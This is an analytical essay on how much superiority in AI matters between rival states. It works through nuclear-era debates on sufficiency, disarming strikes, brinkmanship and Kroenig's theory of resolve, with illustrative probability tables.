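# How much superiority in AI matters between rival states

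## The question and its nuclear origin

Rival states compare their strength, and they now include artificial intelligence (AI) in the comparison. A state with better AI than its rival may hope to find targets faster, break into more networks and plan better in a war. Strategic studies, the study of how states use and threaten force, covers two questions about this advantage: how much better a state's AI has to be before its rival must take account of it, and whether there is a point beyond which a larger lead makes no difference.

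*The Age of AI* (2021), by former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, raises three questions about superiority in AI. The first is how large a state's margin of superiority, the amount by which its capability exceeds a rival's, must be to assure defence or victory. Nathan Gardels quotes the other two in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on the book. The second is "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" The third considers the state that is behind, and asks what "degree of inferiority would remain meaningful in a crisis" if both sides used everything they had.

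The questions arose from a difference between AI and older weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could locate and count each other's silos, bases and warheads, and arms treaties gave them an agreed tally. Gardels explains that AI and cyber capabilities offer nothing similar to count. Each side has to guess what the other has, and is likely to build for the worst case.

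AI also differs from nuclear weapons in other ways. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. She reports that critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that private firms do much of the research, and that AI work is digital and hard to detect. She concludes that the nuclear precedent is still useful, partly because its concepts are precise enough to show where the two cases differ. Superiority is a good example of such a concept, and Kissinger had already had difficulty with it 47 years before *The Age of AI*.

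### Kissinger's remark of 1974 and his regret

For roughly the first 25 years after the Second World War, the United States was far ahead in long-range nuclear weapons. In 1965, the Soviet Union had about 220 intercontinental missiles on land and 100 on submarines, according to figures Kissinger later gave in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. By the middle of 1970, the Soviet Union had caught up. President Nixon had by then dropped superiority as a stated aim, saying at a press conference in January 1969 that he preferred the word "sufficiency" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*).

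The two governments meanwhile opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missiles on each side for five years and left the Soviet Union with more of them. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the talks, then persuaded Congress to pass a resolution calling for equal limits in any later treaty. His allies argued that Soviet missiles had greater throw-weight, meaning they could carry heavier loads, and that Moscow might use this advantage to build a superior capacity to fight a nuclear war.

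Kissinger was therefore bargaining under pressure in 1974. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an excerpt from his memoirs in Time, Kissinger (1982) recalls that in March the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a limit of 1,100 missiles with multiple warheads for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger thought an advantage of 100 too small, given the Soviet lead in other categories, and asked for a much wider gap. Brezhnev replied that agreeing to it would destroy him. The talks stalled until the Moscow summit that summer. On July 1, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that Kissinger had said almost nothing about the new American bomber and the Trident submarine, and Kissinger offered to slow Trident from two boats a year to one. The two sides settled only on a framework, in which the next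 agreement should run for ten years.

At a press conference in Moscow the same week, Kissinger answered a question about all this with the reply people remember him for. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he said, then asked what it signified "politically, militarily, operationally, at these levels of numbers" and what one could do with it. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* gives the full wording but attaches it to the Vladivostok accord, which Brezhnev and President Ford did not reach until November. *Moscow arms pact limited in scope*, a news report of July 4, quotes Kissinger making the point more calmly at a briefing, where he called the idea that either country could easily achieve superiority "almost devoid, in this situation, of any strategic meaning".

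Kissinger took the remark back five years later, when he was out of office and the Senate was considering SALT II, the treaty that President Carter had signed in June 1979. In a footnote to his written statement of July 31, he said that he had come to regret his answer, which reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He wrote that the race is indeed futile as long as both sides keep up the balance, but that if the United States dropped out on its own, younger Soviet leaders would probably work out in time what to do with superiority.

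Fatigue does not fully explain the change. After Nixon resigned that August, Kissinger privately gave Ford much the same advice, warning him that talk of strategic superiority was misleading. Kissinger's role had also changed. In 1974 he was defending his own negotiations, and in 1979 he was making his support for someone else's treaty conditional on a programme of new weapons. In its introduction to a 1982 text by the strategist Keith Payne, the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes him as moving from the view that superiority was meaningless to the view that American superiority had been of value. That fairly summarises the testimony as a whole, but he concedes less in the footnote, where he still treats extra weapons as pointless between two sides that keep pace.

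The committee's chairman, Frank Church, was not persuaded. He said the Soviet Union had provoked crises over Berlin and Cuba when the United States was well ahead, so American superiority had evidently not restrained it. Kissinger answered that superiority had not deterred these adventures but had deterred "their success". Church and Kissinger drew opposite lessons from the same few crises, and scholars have continued to do so.

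### The terms of the nuclear debate

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could once have carried out such a strike, or could at least have cut the Soviet reply to "tolerable levels". Such a reply is called a second strike, and a state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. President Carter illustrated this in January 1979 with a single Poseidon submarine, which was relatively safe from attack and carried enough warheads to destroy every large and medium-sized Soviet city.

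Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. In 1979, Kissinger was alarmed by Soviet counterforce missiles, which he expected to be accurate enough by 1982 to wipe out America's land-based missiles in their silos. Damage limitation is the broader aim of reducing the harm from a rival's retaliation, either by destroying its weapons on the ground or by intercepting them in flight. The anti-missile system around Moscow was a modest attempt at damage limitation.

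In a hypothetical case, a state has 100 missiles with one warhead each. Its rival's counterforce strike destroys 90, the state launches the other ten, and the rival's defences stop five. The rival has kept out 95 per cent of the arsenal but may still lose five cities. Much of the dispute over nuclear superiority is about whether any leader would find that result tolerable, and whether the leader could be sure in advance that five warheads would get through and not 30.

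Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms in fear of the other. The usual example is the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems, part of the first SALT agreements. Each power gave up all but a token defence and so left itself open to retaliation, which removed one reason for the other to build more missiles. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns incentives to strike first once a confrontation has begun. It is weak when a state doubts that its forces would survive an attack. Kissinger said in his testimony that such a state could be driven to fire first "even against its will", because it might lose the means to fire at all if it waited.

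Paul Nitze, who had resigned from the American SALT delegation and became one of the strongest critics of the talks, defined strategic stability more broadly. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes him as also requiring that neither side be likely to use nuclear arms "as a means of decisive pressure". On his definition, a large margin can be destabilising even when neither side is tempted to launch. The narrower definition is better suited to asking what superiority is worth, because it does not assume that a lead produces pressure.

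### What a comparison of AI capability compares

Even with nuclear weapons, which side was ahead depended on what one counted. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more missiles and could lift more weight with them, while the United States had more warheads because it had fitted several to each missile. SALT II would have made the Soviet Union give up about 250 launchers and bombers, but Kissinger expected the number of warheads on Soviet land-based missiles to rise from 3,200 to more than 6,000 over the same years.

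With AI there are at least three candidates. One is frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of these, so a national lead is in practice the lead of one or a few firms. Another is compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the models. It is the easiest of the three to count because it consists of chips, buildings and electricity, and Hatz notes that several proposals for controlling AI would treat advanced chips much as nuclear treaties treat fissile material. The third is the AI that armed forces have fielded, such as software that picks out targets in images, drones that navigate without a pilot, and tools for cyber attack and defence.

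A state can lead in one of these three and trail in another. Suppose state A's companies have the best models and the most compute, but its armed forces have barely begun to use them. State B trains weaker models and has put them into thousands of drones. In a war next month, B might well have the better military AI. In a war five years from now, A's compute could matter more, if A has turned it into equipment and trained units by then. Anyone who claims that one country is "ahead in AI", including the United States or China, needs to say which of the three they mean and for what date.

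### Ratio, level and time

There are also three ways to state the margin once the thing compared is fixed. A ratio divides one side's capability by the other's. A difference in level subtracts one from the other. A lead in time is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. In March 1974, Brezhnev offered limits of 1,100 missiles against 1,000, which is a ratio of 1.1 and a difference of 100.

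A gap can be growing by one of the three measures but not by another. In an invented example, state A has 10 units of compute in year 0, and state B reaches each of A's totals exactly one year later.

| Year | State A | State B | Ratio | Difference | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 1 year |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 1 year |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 20 | 1 year |

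Between year 1 and year 3 the ratio falls, the difference doubles and the lead in time stays the same. An official in state B could truthfully report that the country was catching up, falling further behind or holding its place.

The length of a lead also depends on the pace of growth. If the leader doubles its compute every year, having twice its rival's compute puts it one year ahead. At growth of 10 per cent a year, the same ratio puts it about seven years ahead.

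The right measure depends on what the advantage is supposed to do. If the outcome of a battle depends on how many systems each side can run at once, the ratio or the difference is the natural measure. If it depends on having something the rival lacks, such as a way into its networks that the rival will find and close in a year, the lead in time matters more. Frontier models add a complication because test scores have no natural unit, so a model that scores 80 is not twice as capable as one that scores 40. Comparing when two countries first reached the same score avoids this problem, but the next delay may differ from the last, and the tests may be poor guides to capability.

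### Four answers

Writers on nuclear weapons and on AI have given four main answers to the question of how much superiority matters.

- Superiority stops mattering once a rival can retaliate, because a state with a secure second-strike capability can do unacceptable damage however far behind it is.
- Every increase in superiority helps in a crisis, because the side that would suffer less in a war can run greater risks and will more often get its way.
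- A lead in AI becomes decisive past a threshold, because once a model can write its own successor, as Sebastian Mallaby puts the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, its owner moves ahead so fast that nobody catches up.
- Rivals cannot know the margin between them, so they act on guesses about it and on the fear of having guessed wrong.

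## The view that superiority stops mattering once a rival can retaliate

The economist Jacob Viner and his former student Bernard Brodie, a naval historian, worked out the core of this view soon after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb. In September 1945, Viner wrote for a conference at the University of Chicago that retaliation "in equal terms" was unavoidable and that this made the atomic bomb a deterrent to war. He expected the American monopoly to end and a period of equal destructiveness to follow. Theodore Draper recounted this history in a 1983 lecture printed in The New York Review of Books and credited Brodie with the classic statement of the idea.

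### From Brodie to Bundy

In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) responded to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie argued that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own hours or days later would suffer far more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, and he argued that even a guaranteed victory would not justify such losses.

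Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, was enough to deter an attack, because "the prediction is more important than the fact". Since both sides would suffer incalculable losses, it would make "relatively little difference" if one of them had more bombs and better protection. In one example, 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck either country's economy, so a side with 6,000 has gained little over a side with 2,000. He allowed that better aircraft or rockets might give one power an enormous lead, but only up to a common level, beyond which further development "may matter little". His argument is an early answer to the question Kissinger and his co-authors later asked about AI: when does superiority stop being meaningful?

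The political scientist Robert Jervis restated the argument in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He was defending assured destruction, the policy of relying on a second-strike capability against an enemy's cities. The competing policy, flexible response, called for forces suited to many kinds of limited nuclear war. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could devastate the country. Once both superpowers had second-strike capability, the side losing the battle could still destroy the winner's cities, so military superiority no longer assured victory. In a later book, which Arms Control Wonk (2018) quotes, Jervis wrote that superiority gives neither side much leverage "without the ability to protect one's civilization".

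McGeorge Bundy was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In 1982 he and three other former officials, including Kennedy's defence secretary Robert McNamara, warned that any use of nuclear weapons risked a general war that would bring "ruin to all and victory to none". The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) cites the line as a statement of the case against superiority.

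According to a WGBH television interview, apparently with Bundy, McNamara also had a practical reason for adopting assured destruction as a yardstick. Counterforce gave the Pentagon no point at which to stop buying, because every new Soviet missile required more American weapons to destroy it. If both sides followed the theory, the contest was "by definition one without limit". But a government can meet a requirement to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. McNamara did not apply the principle strictly. According to the same interview, he also wanted some capacity to limit damage to the United States, and he left the armed forces' plans for striking military targets in place.

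In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026), Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz argue that once a state has second-strike capability, additional warheads give it "only the illusion of leverage". They separate deterrence, which uses threats to stop a rival from acting, from compellence, which uses threats to make a rival act or give something up. A modest force is enough to deter, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. Compellence is much harder, because few people will believe a threat to start a nuclear war over anything less than national survival. Their case covers attacks on a state's own homeland and sets aside the protection of allies, where they concede that credibility is a far more acute problem. It therefore leaves out much of what the superpowers quarrelled about, including Berlin.

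### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state keeps its retaliatory weapons at N separate sites, and an attacker destroys each site with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p^N, and the average number of survivors is N × (1 − p). For 200 sites, the results are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
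|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 0.95 | 10 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9997 | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker who raises p, the probability of destroying each target, from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of survivors but still has practically no chance of destroying them all. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases that chance from 13 per cent to 82 per cent. A 95 per cent chance requires a p slightly above 0.9997, which means failing against about one target in 3,900.

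Superiority in AI does little to help an attacker escape retaliation until the AI's performance is nearly perfect. Its value then rises sharply, at around the point where the attacker expects fewer than one missile launcher to survive. An AI system that finds 95 of every 100 launchers is quite different technically from one that finds 90, but neither would let its owner escape retaliation.

The defender can move the jump by adding targets. An attacker with a p of 0.999 has an 82 per cent chance of hitting all of 200 targets, 67 per cent for 400 and only 14 per cent for 2,000. To keep the same odds, the attacker has to halve its failure rate each time the defender doubles the number of targets. Cheap decoys work as well as real launchers if the attacker cannot tell them apart.

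After a first strike, the attacker can use missile defence to try to stop the warheads that survived. If five survive, each is aimed at a different city, and the defences stop each with probability 0.9, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of losing at least one city. Even a very good defence against ordinary bombs can be a poor one against nuclear weapons. On 28 August 1944, Britain's defences shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached England. Brodie remarked that Londoners would not have considered this a good record if the other four had been atomic bombs.

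Defences help most when a state can already destroy nearly everything on the ground. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 single-warhead missiles has a 13 per cent chance of suffering no hits. If it can also intercept 90 per cent of the missiles launched at it, that chance rises to 82 per cent, the same gain as from cutting its failures on the ground tenfold. The attacker fares much worse if one survivor carries many warheads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single missile submarine can carry up to 200. If one escaped and fired all 200, a 90 per cent defence would let through about 20 on average.

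### When weapons fail together

All these figures assume that each target survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose instead that all 200 weapons depend on orders sent through one command network, and that the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of cutting it. The chance that no weapon fires is then 99 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for independent targets with the same p. The average number of weapons fired is still two, because there is a 1 per cent chance that all 200 fire.

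An attack on command systems could therefore make a moderate advantage valuable much earlier than the table suggests. With a p of only 0.90, an attacker has almost no chance of destroying all 200 independent targets. But if it also has an even chance of silencing the whole force by attacking its command systems, its chance of escaping retaliation is about 50 per cent. Brodie warned in 1946 that the United States had put its president, the president's successors and its top commanders in one city, where a single bomb might cause "complete confusion".

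Governments have tried to remove this weakness by letting parts of the force act alone. A British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, for the commander to open if he or she concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected the loss of the national leadership. With arrangements like these, the attacker must again deal with every submarine separately, which brings the problem back towards the independent case. On the same podcast, Winter-Levy suggested that a cyber attack on a command network might only buy time, which the attacker would then need to find submarines and mobile launchers.

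Failures can also be correlated in a way that hurts the attacker. If one AI system locates all the targets, a single successful deception might make every location wrong at once. If the probability of that is 10 per cent, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however well the system performs otherwise. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI could improve military deception enough to work as a "fog of war machine", a phrase cited in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. If so, deterrence could survive better AI on both sides.

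### Staking a country on an untested system

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, applied the sufficiency argument to AI in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and then in their 80,000 Hours interview. They list three ways AI might undo a rival's second-strike capability: by finding all its weapons for a disarming strike, by disabling its command networks, or by making missile defence work. They doubt that AI will bring any of these close enough to certainty. Even if it did, they argue, a leader would still have to decide to use the capability.

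Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president would have to believe this, and also that no countermeasure had fooled the system, before firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. Nobody can rehearse such an attack. Even malware is difficult to test, because an intrusion into the real command network could look like the start of a war, and a simulated network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which is a closely guarded secret.

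The arithmetic supports them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 3,900 attempts, its builders would need about 11,700 successes in a row under realistic conditions. No navy will get that many trials against enemy submarines. The leader's doubt about p therefore matters more than the estimate itself. If experts estimate p at 0.999 but there is a one-in-five chance that it is really 0.95, the probability of complete success falls from 82 per cent to about 65 per cent.

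A leader could still be overconfident. Brodie did not rule out that "irresponsible or desperate men" would again govern powerful states, and hoped at least to persuade their generals that aggression would bring serious losses. Users might also trust an AI system too much on this question if it had been right for years about everything they could check.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also note that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the several years when it alone had the bomb. American leaders did not expect the public to accept a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. This is some evidence that norms and politics restrain a state with a large lead. But the American stockpile was small in the early years and an attack might not have been decisive, which weakens this evidence.

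### Technical and political dominance

A state might also have an overwhelming technical advantage and still fail to get its way. Winter-Levy gives the examples of Vietnam and the Taliban, which both defeated the United States despite having far inferior technology. He adds that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but have had little success in forcing it to do things it strongly opposes. The American economy is also about 15 times the size of Russia's. He argues that nuclear weapons limit how far a state can coerce a rival. A state can press a nuclear-armed rival on many matters, but threatening the rival's territory or the survival of its government risks nuclear escalation.

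North Vietnam and the Taliban won without nuclear weapons, so their victories show that a weaker side can outlast a stronger one that cares less about the result, not that retaliation cancels superiority. North Korea fits the argument better. Nuclear weapons probably made it harder to coerce, but it had already withstood American pressure for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with Chinese support and with artillery in range of Seoul.

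The Institute for Law & AI uses the same reasoning to pose a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the race to build it will not "rule the world". If AGI undermines deterrence, the race is a grave danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. The dilemma is sound as far as it goes, but many outcomes lie between ruling the world and gaining nothing. A state whose rivals could all retaliate might still use an AI lead to win markets, influence third countries or prevail in a limited conventional war. The sufficiency argument limits what superiority can achieve against a nuclear power's vital interests, but it doesn't establish how much superiority can achieve when lesser interests are at stake.

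### How much damage is unacceptable

So far, a strike has counted as a failure if one weapon survives it. In her biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley reports that he privately held this standard during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he decided that one Soviet warhead on one American city would be unacceptable. In April 1968, according to Preble and Ruiz, Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, told a Senate subcommittee that even 25 per cent casualties might not be enough to deter if American losses were disproportionately higher. McNamara was considering his own country's losses, while Brown was estimating what would restrain the enemy. Still, within a few years, senior officials in the same department had used standards that ranged from one city to a quarter of a population.

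The chance of an acceptable result depends heavily on how many surviving weapons a leader would tolerate. If the limit is five out of 200, a p of 0.99 gives a 98 per cent chance, compared with 13 per cent if the leader can accept none. With a p of 0.95, the chance under the five-weapon limit is only 6 per cent. The chance still rises sharply, but now between 0.95 and 0.99, a level of performance that a large technical lead could more plausibly reach.

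Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement over whether nuclear superiority matters once a rival can retaliate. He says most academic specialists think being able to destroy 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal makes no real difference, because the other 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American policy has nevertheless long favoured damage limitation, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. He thinks what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question rather than a technological one, and that nobody can settle it in advance because the answer depends on the leader and the stakes.

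The stakes matter because a leader compares the result of striking first with the result of holding back. In peacetime, holding back means no war, so losing five cities would be a catastrophe. A leader convinced that the rival is about to fire all 200 weapons compares losing five cities with being hit by all 200, and may strike with a system that would have seemed hopelessly unreliable a month before. The sufficiency argument is therefore strongest in quiet times and weaker in the kind of crisis it is meant to cover. Brodie would reply that fear of atomic attack is unlikely to be low in any country, whatever its form of government. That is probably right, but such fear may also lead a leader to strike first.

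### Whether retaliatory forces stay safe

Brodie called guaranteeing the ability to retaliate "the first and most vital step" in any American security programme. He also expected that a state would be encouraged to attack if it could use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation, so by his reasoning superiority would matter again if retaliation were no longer assured.

Several scholars think later writers were too confident on this point. Preble and Ruiz cite Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, and separately Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, as arguing that second-strike forces are less secure than the theory assumes and that competing for an advantage is therefore rational. The superpowers' behaviour gives this some support, since it is hard to see why both spent so much on extra capability for so long if it brought no benefit. Preble and Ruiz, however, attribute the American spending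 to a lasting distortion in strategic thinking. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Stephen Walt accepts the core logic but doubts that nuclear weapons changed politics as much as Jervis expected.

Newer weapons have reopened the question of whether superiority matters once a rival can retaliate. Manuel Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, argues that long-range non-nuclear weapons are reducing confidence that retaliatory forces would survive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large enough gap in AI could do the same through counterforce.

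Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that a state's ability to retaliate does not survive automatically. They expect states to preserve it through continual moves and countermoves, many of them cheap and low-tech. They think the outcome depends on whether the leader's AI advances faster than the rival can adapt to it. If it does, the rival will be vulnerable for a time, and Winter-Levy notes that it might not know. The rival would see a new network of ocean sensors or a large interceptor programme being built, but it would not see better software for analysing intelligence that the leader already collects.

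Brodie had a similar fear about the bomb itself, and called a concealed monopoly one of the most disastrous situations imaginable for world peace. A hidden ability to find every launcher would be useful for a surprise attack but much less useful for coercion. A rival gives way only to a threat it knows about, and once it knows, it can start moving its launchers.

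## The view that every increase in superiority helps in a crisis

A threat can fail if the rival does not believe it, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant dispute sounds like a bluff when the rival can retaliate. Yet the superpowers did press each other in crises, and sometimes one of them gave way. Some strategists explain these crises as contests in risk-taking, and argue that superiority helps a state win them.

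### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A state cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can make one more likely to start through accident or loss of control, for example by putting bombers on alert or sending warships to stop the other side's freighters. *Just Like Yesterday?*, Paul Avey's 2023 review of recent books on nuclear competition, notes that Schelling even considered conventional war a way to raise the risk of a larger one. Each step endangers both sides, and either side can end the danger by giving way. This kind of competition is called brinkmanship.

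History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's illustration of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the jumper would die too. But either can edge towards the drop, where the ground is loose and a slip would kill both. The other then has to decide whether winning the argument is worth the risk.

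If neither climber falls, the one with more resolve wins the argument. Resolve here means how much risk of disaster a climber will accept before giving way. Most earlier writers thought resolve depended on how much each side cared about the dispute. Robert Powell, who turned Schelling's idea into formal game theory, concluded that the nuclear balance made no difference to such a contest.

### Kroenig's theory

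The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagreed with Powell on this point. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), and at greater length in his book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), he argued that superiority affects resolve. He defines the superior state as the one that would suffer less in a nuclear war. Because it has less to lose, it can accept more risk and will usually hold out longer than its rival. He reports that superior states won more often in a set of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents, though critics dispute which crises belong in the set.

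Kroenig gives three reasons why a state with a larger arsenal than its rival's should expect less damage. The state has more warheads for destroying the rival's weapons before launch. The rival has fewer warheads to fire, and it has more military targets to hit before it can turn to cities. All three advantages grow as the gap widens, so according to the theory a wider gap should always make the superior side more likely to prevail.

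Kroenig compares such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He expects the driver of the smaller car to swerve first, although a crash would be terrible for both drivers. T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College asked why the driver of the larger car would risk death just to have "the smaller posthumous bill at the auto shop". Kroenig replied that the comparison with two dead drivers is wrong, because millions of people would survive even the most catastrophic nuclear war.

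Preble and Ruiz think the theory contradicts itself. Kroenig attributes superiority to counterforce, the ability to destroy the rival's weapons, but he measures resolve by expected deaths, which they associate with attacks on cities. This objection is weak because the deaths that matter to a leader's resolve are those at home, and destroying the rival's weapons is a way to reduce them.

### How much risk each side can accept

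To calculate how large an advantage the theory implies, suppose a state gains V if it wins the crisis, loses C if the crisis ends in nuclear war, and gains nothing if it backs down. If it stands firm, nuclear war occurs with probability r, and otherwise the rival yields. The expected value of standing firm is (1 − r)V − rC, which is positive when r is below V/(V + C).

| State | Value of winning (V) | Loss in a disaster (C) | Highest acceptable risk |
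|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, limited damage | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Inferior, limited damage | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Superior, ruinous damage | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Inferior, ruinous damage | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Inferior, ruinous damage, higher stakes | 4 | 2,000 | 0.20% |

When damage is limited, the superior side can make a move that carries a 6 per cent risk of disaster, and its rival will not accept the same risk to respond. When damage is ruinous, the superior side still accepts about twice as much risk as its rival, but their limits are only 0.10 and 0.05 per cent. No leader can distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance of war from a 1-in-2,000 chance in the middle of a crisis. If the mildest available step carries a 1 per cent risk, it exceeds both limits, and superiority has no effect on what either side does.

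Kroenig is therefore right that, in this model, a state that expects less damage always has more resolve. But the gain can become too small to be useful. Halving a loss of 20 raises the acceptable risk by 4.3 percentage points, while halving a loss of 2,000 raises it by 0.05 percentage points.

In the last row of the table, the inferior side has four times as much to gain from winning as the superior side. It can accept a risk of 0.20 per cent, twice the superior side's limit, although it would still suffer twice the damage. The limit depends only on the ratio of C to V, so a twofold difference in stakes cancels a twofold difference in damage. To match the inferior side's limit, the superior side would have to halve its expected loss again, from 1,000 to 500.

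Kroenig accepts that stakes matter, and they help to explain why he thinks superiority is especially valuable to the United States. It has promised to defend more than 30 allies, so it might have to face Russia over Estonia or China over Japan. An ally's territory is normally worth less to Washington than American territory, which lowers V, and superiority can help make up for this by reducing C.

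Theorists who think retaliation cancels superiority generally expect the side defending the status quo to care more and therefore to win. Avey points out that it is often unclear which side that is. In the superpower crises of 1958 to 1962, each government could see itself as the defender and expect the other to back down first. Two states that both expect this may keep raising the risk until it is higher than either meant to accept. The calculation above leaves out this danger because it assumes that the rival will yield unless disaster comes first.

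C is also hard to measure. Pegahi imagines a war in which a country of one billion people loses 34 million and a country of 100 million loses 33 million. The smaller country counts as superior on a simple comparison of deaths, but it has lost a third of its people and the larger country about 3 per cent. Kroenig answers that each state's tolerance for risk depends on the absolute damage it expects, and that the crisis then sets one state's tolerance against the other's. This answer fits the model but leaves open whether a leader would count deaths, the share of the population killed or the chance of national recovery.

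### Whether damage has a ceiling

The most important objection to Kroenig came from Charles Glaser, one of the main theorists of mutual assured destruction (the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability). The two debated it in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Kroenig's 2018 book with his reply.

Glaser agrees with the theory where ruin is not mutual, but says the point was already well known. A country that would lose one city is in a much better position than one that would lose ten, so the ability to destroy most of a small North Korean arsenal would strengthen the United States in a crisis. He cites a 2003 article in which Powell himself reasoned that a less vulnerable United States would be more resolute. Powell also warned that a more resolute United States might press harder in crises and so become more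 likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

Glaser disagrees with Kroenig about very large wars. Kroenig measures damage by the number of warheads that land, the cities they hit and the people they kill. Glaser argues that these measures lose their meaning once tens of nuclear weapons have exploded on major cities and transport hubs, and certainly once hundreds have. Society could collapse from the loss of energy, communications and ports, and a larger attack would then add little damage. Fires could also darken the sky and ruin harvests for years. In the model, C rises steeply with the first warheads and then levels off. If both sides are on the level part, they have the same C, and a larger arsenal gives neither more resolve.

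Glaser adds that even a real difference in damage might have no political effect. A state that could almost completely destroy the United States might not feel at a disadvantage, even though the United States could do even more damage to it. He doubts that history can settle this, since leaders have almost no experience of such a choice.

Kroenig made three replies. First, he asked why the ceiling should come at tens or hundreds of weapons, when much of the country would survive and officials would still have a duty to protect the survivors. Second, he asked how much risk leaders would run once damage had passed the ceiling. He said it could not be zero, because both superpowers ran some risk of nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. Third, he pointed to what American officials did. In 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, Harold Brown, by then Secretary of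 Defense, told Congress that it was important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit damage.

The first reply has moral force and is a fair challenge to anyone who names an exact threshold. The second weakens Glaser's argument less than Kroenig supposes. If C levels off at 2,000 and V is 1, both sides will accept a risk of up to 0.05 per cent, which is small, constant and above zero. Even if Kroenig is right that further damage always matters somewhat, that adds little to his case, because differences in the acceptable risk at that level are too small for leaders to act on.

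Kroenig also overstates how much Glaser agrees with him. He says Glaser concedes that none of America's present nuclear rivalries, even the one with Russia, meets the conditions for mutual assured destruction. In a footnote, Glaser says only that this is arguably so "according to Kroenig's calculations", in which a Russian retaliatory strike destroys 12 American cities. In his main text, Glaser treats one of the three rivals Kroenig examined as having an assured destruction capability by the standard definitions. They do agree about small arsenals, where the theory is well supported.

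### Why the superpowers kept competing

Brown's testimony is part of a larger historical argument, which starts from the fact that the superpowers kept seeking an advantage after both could retaliate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) try to explain why.

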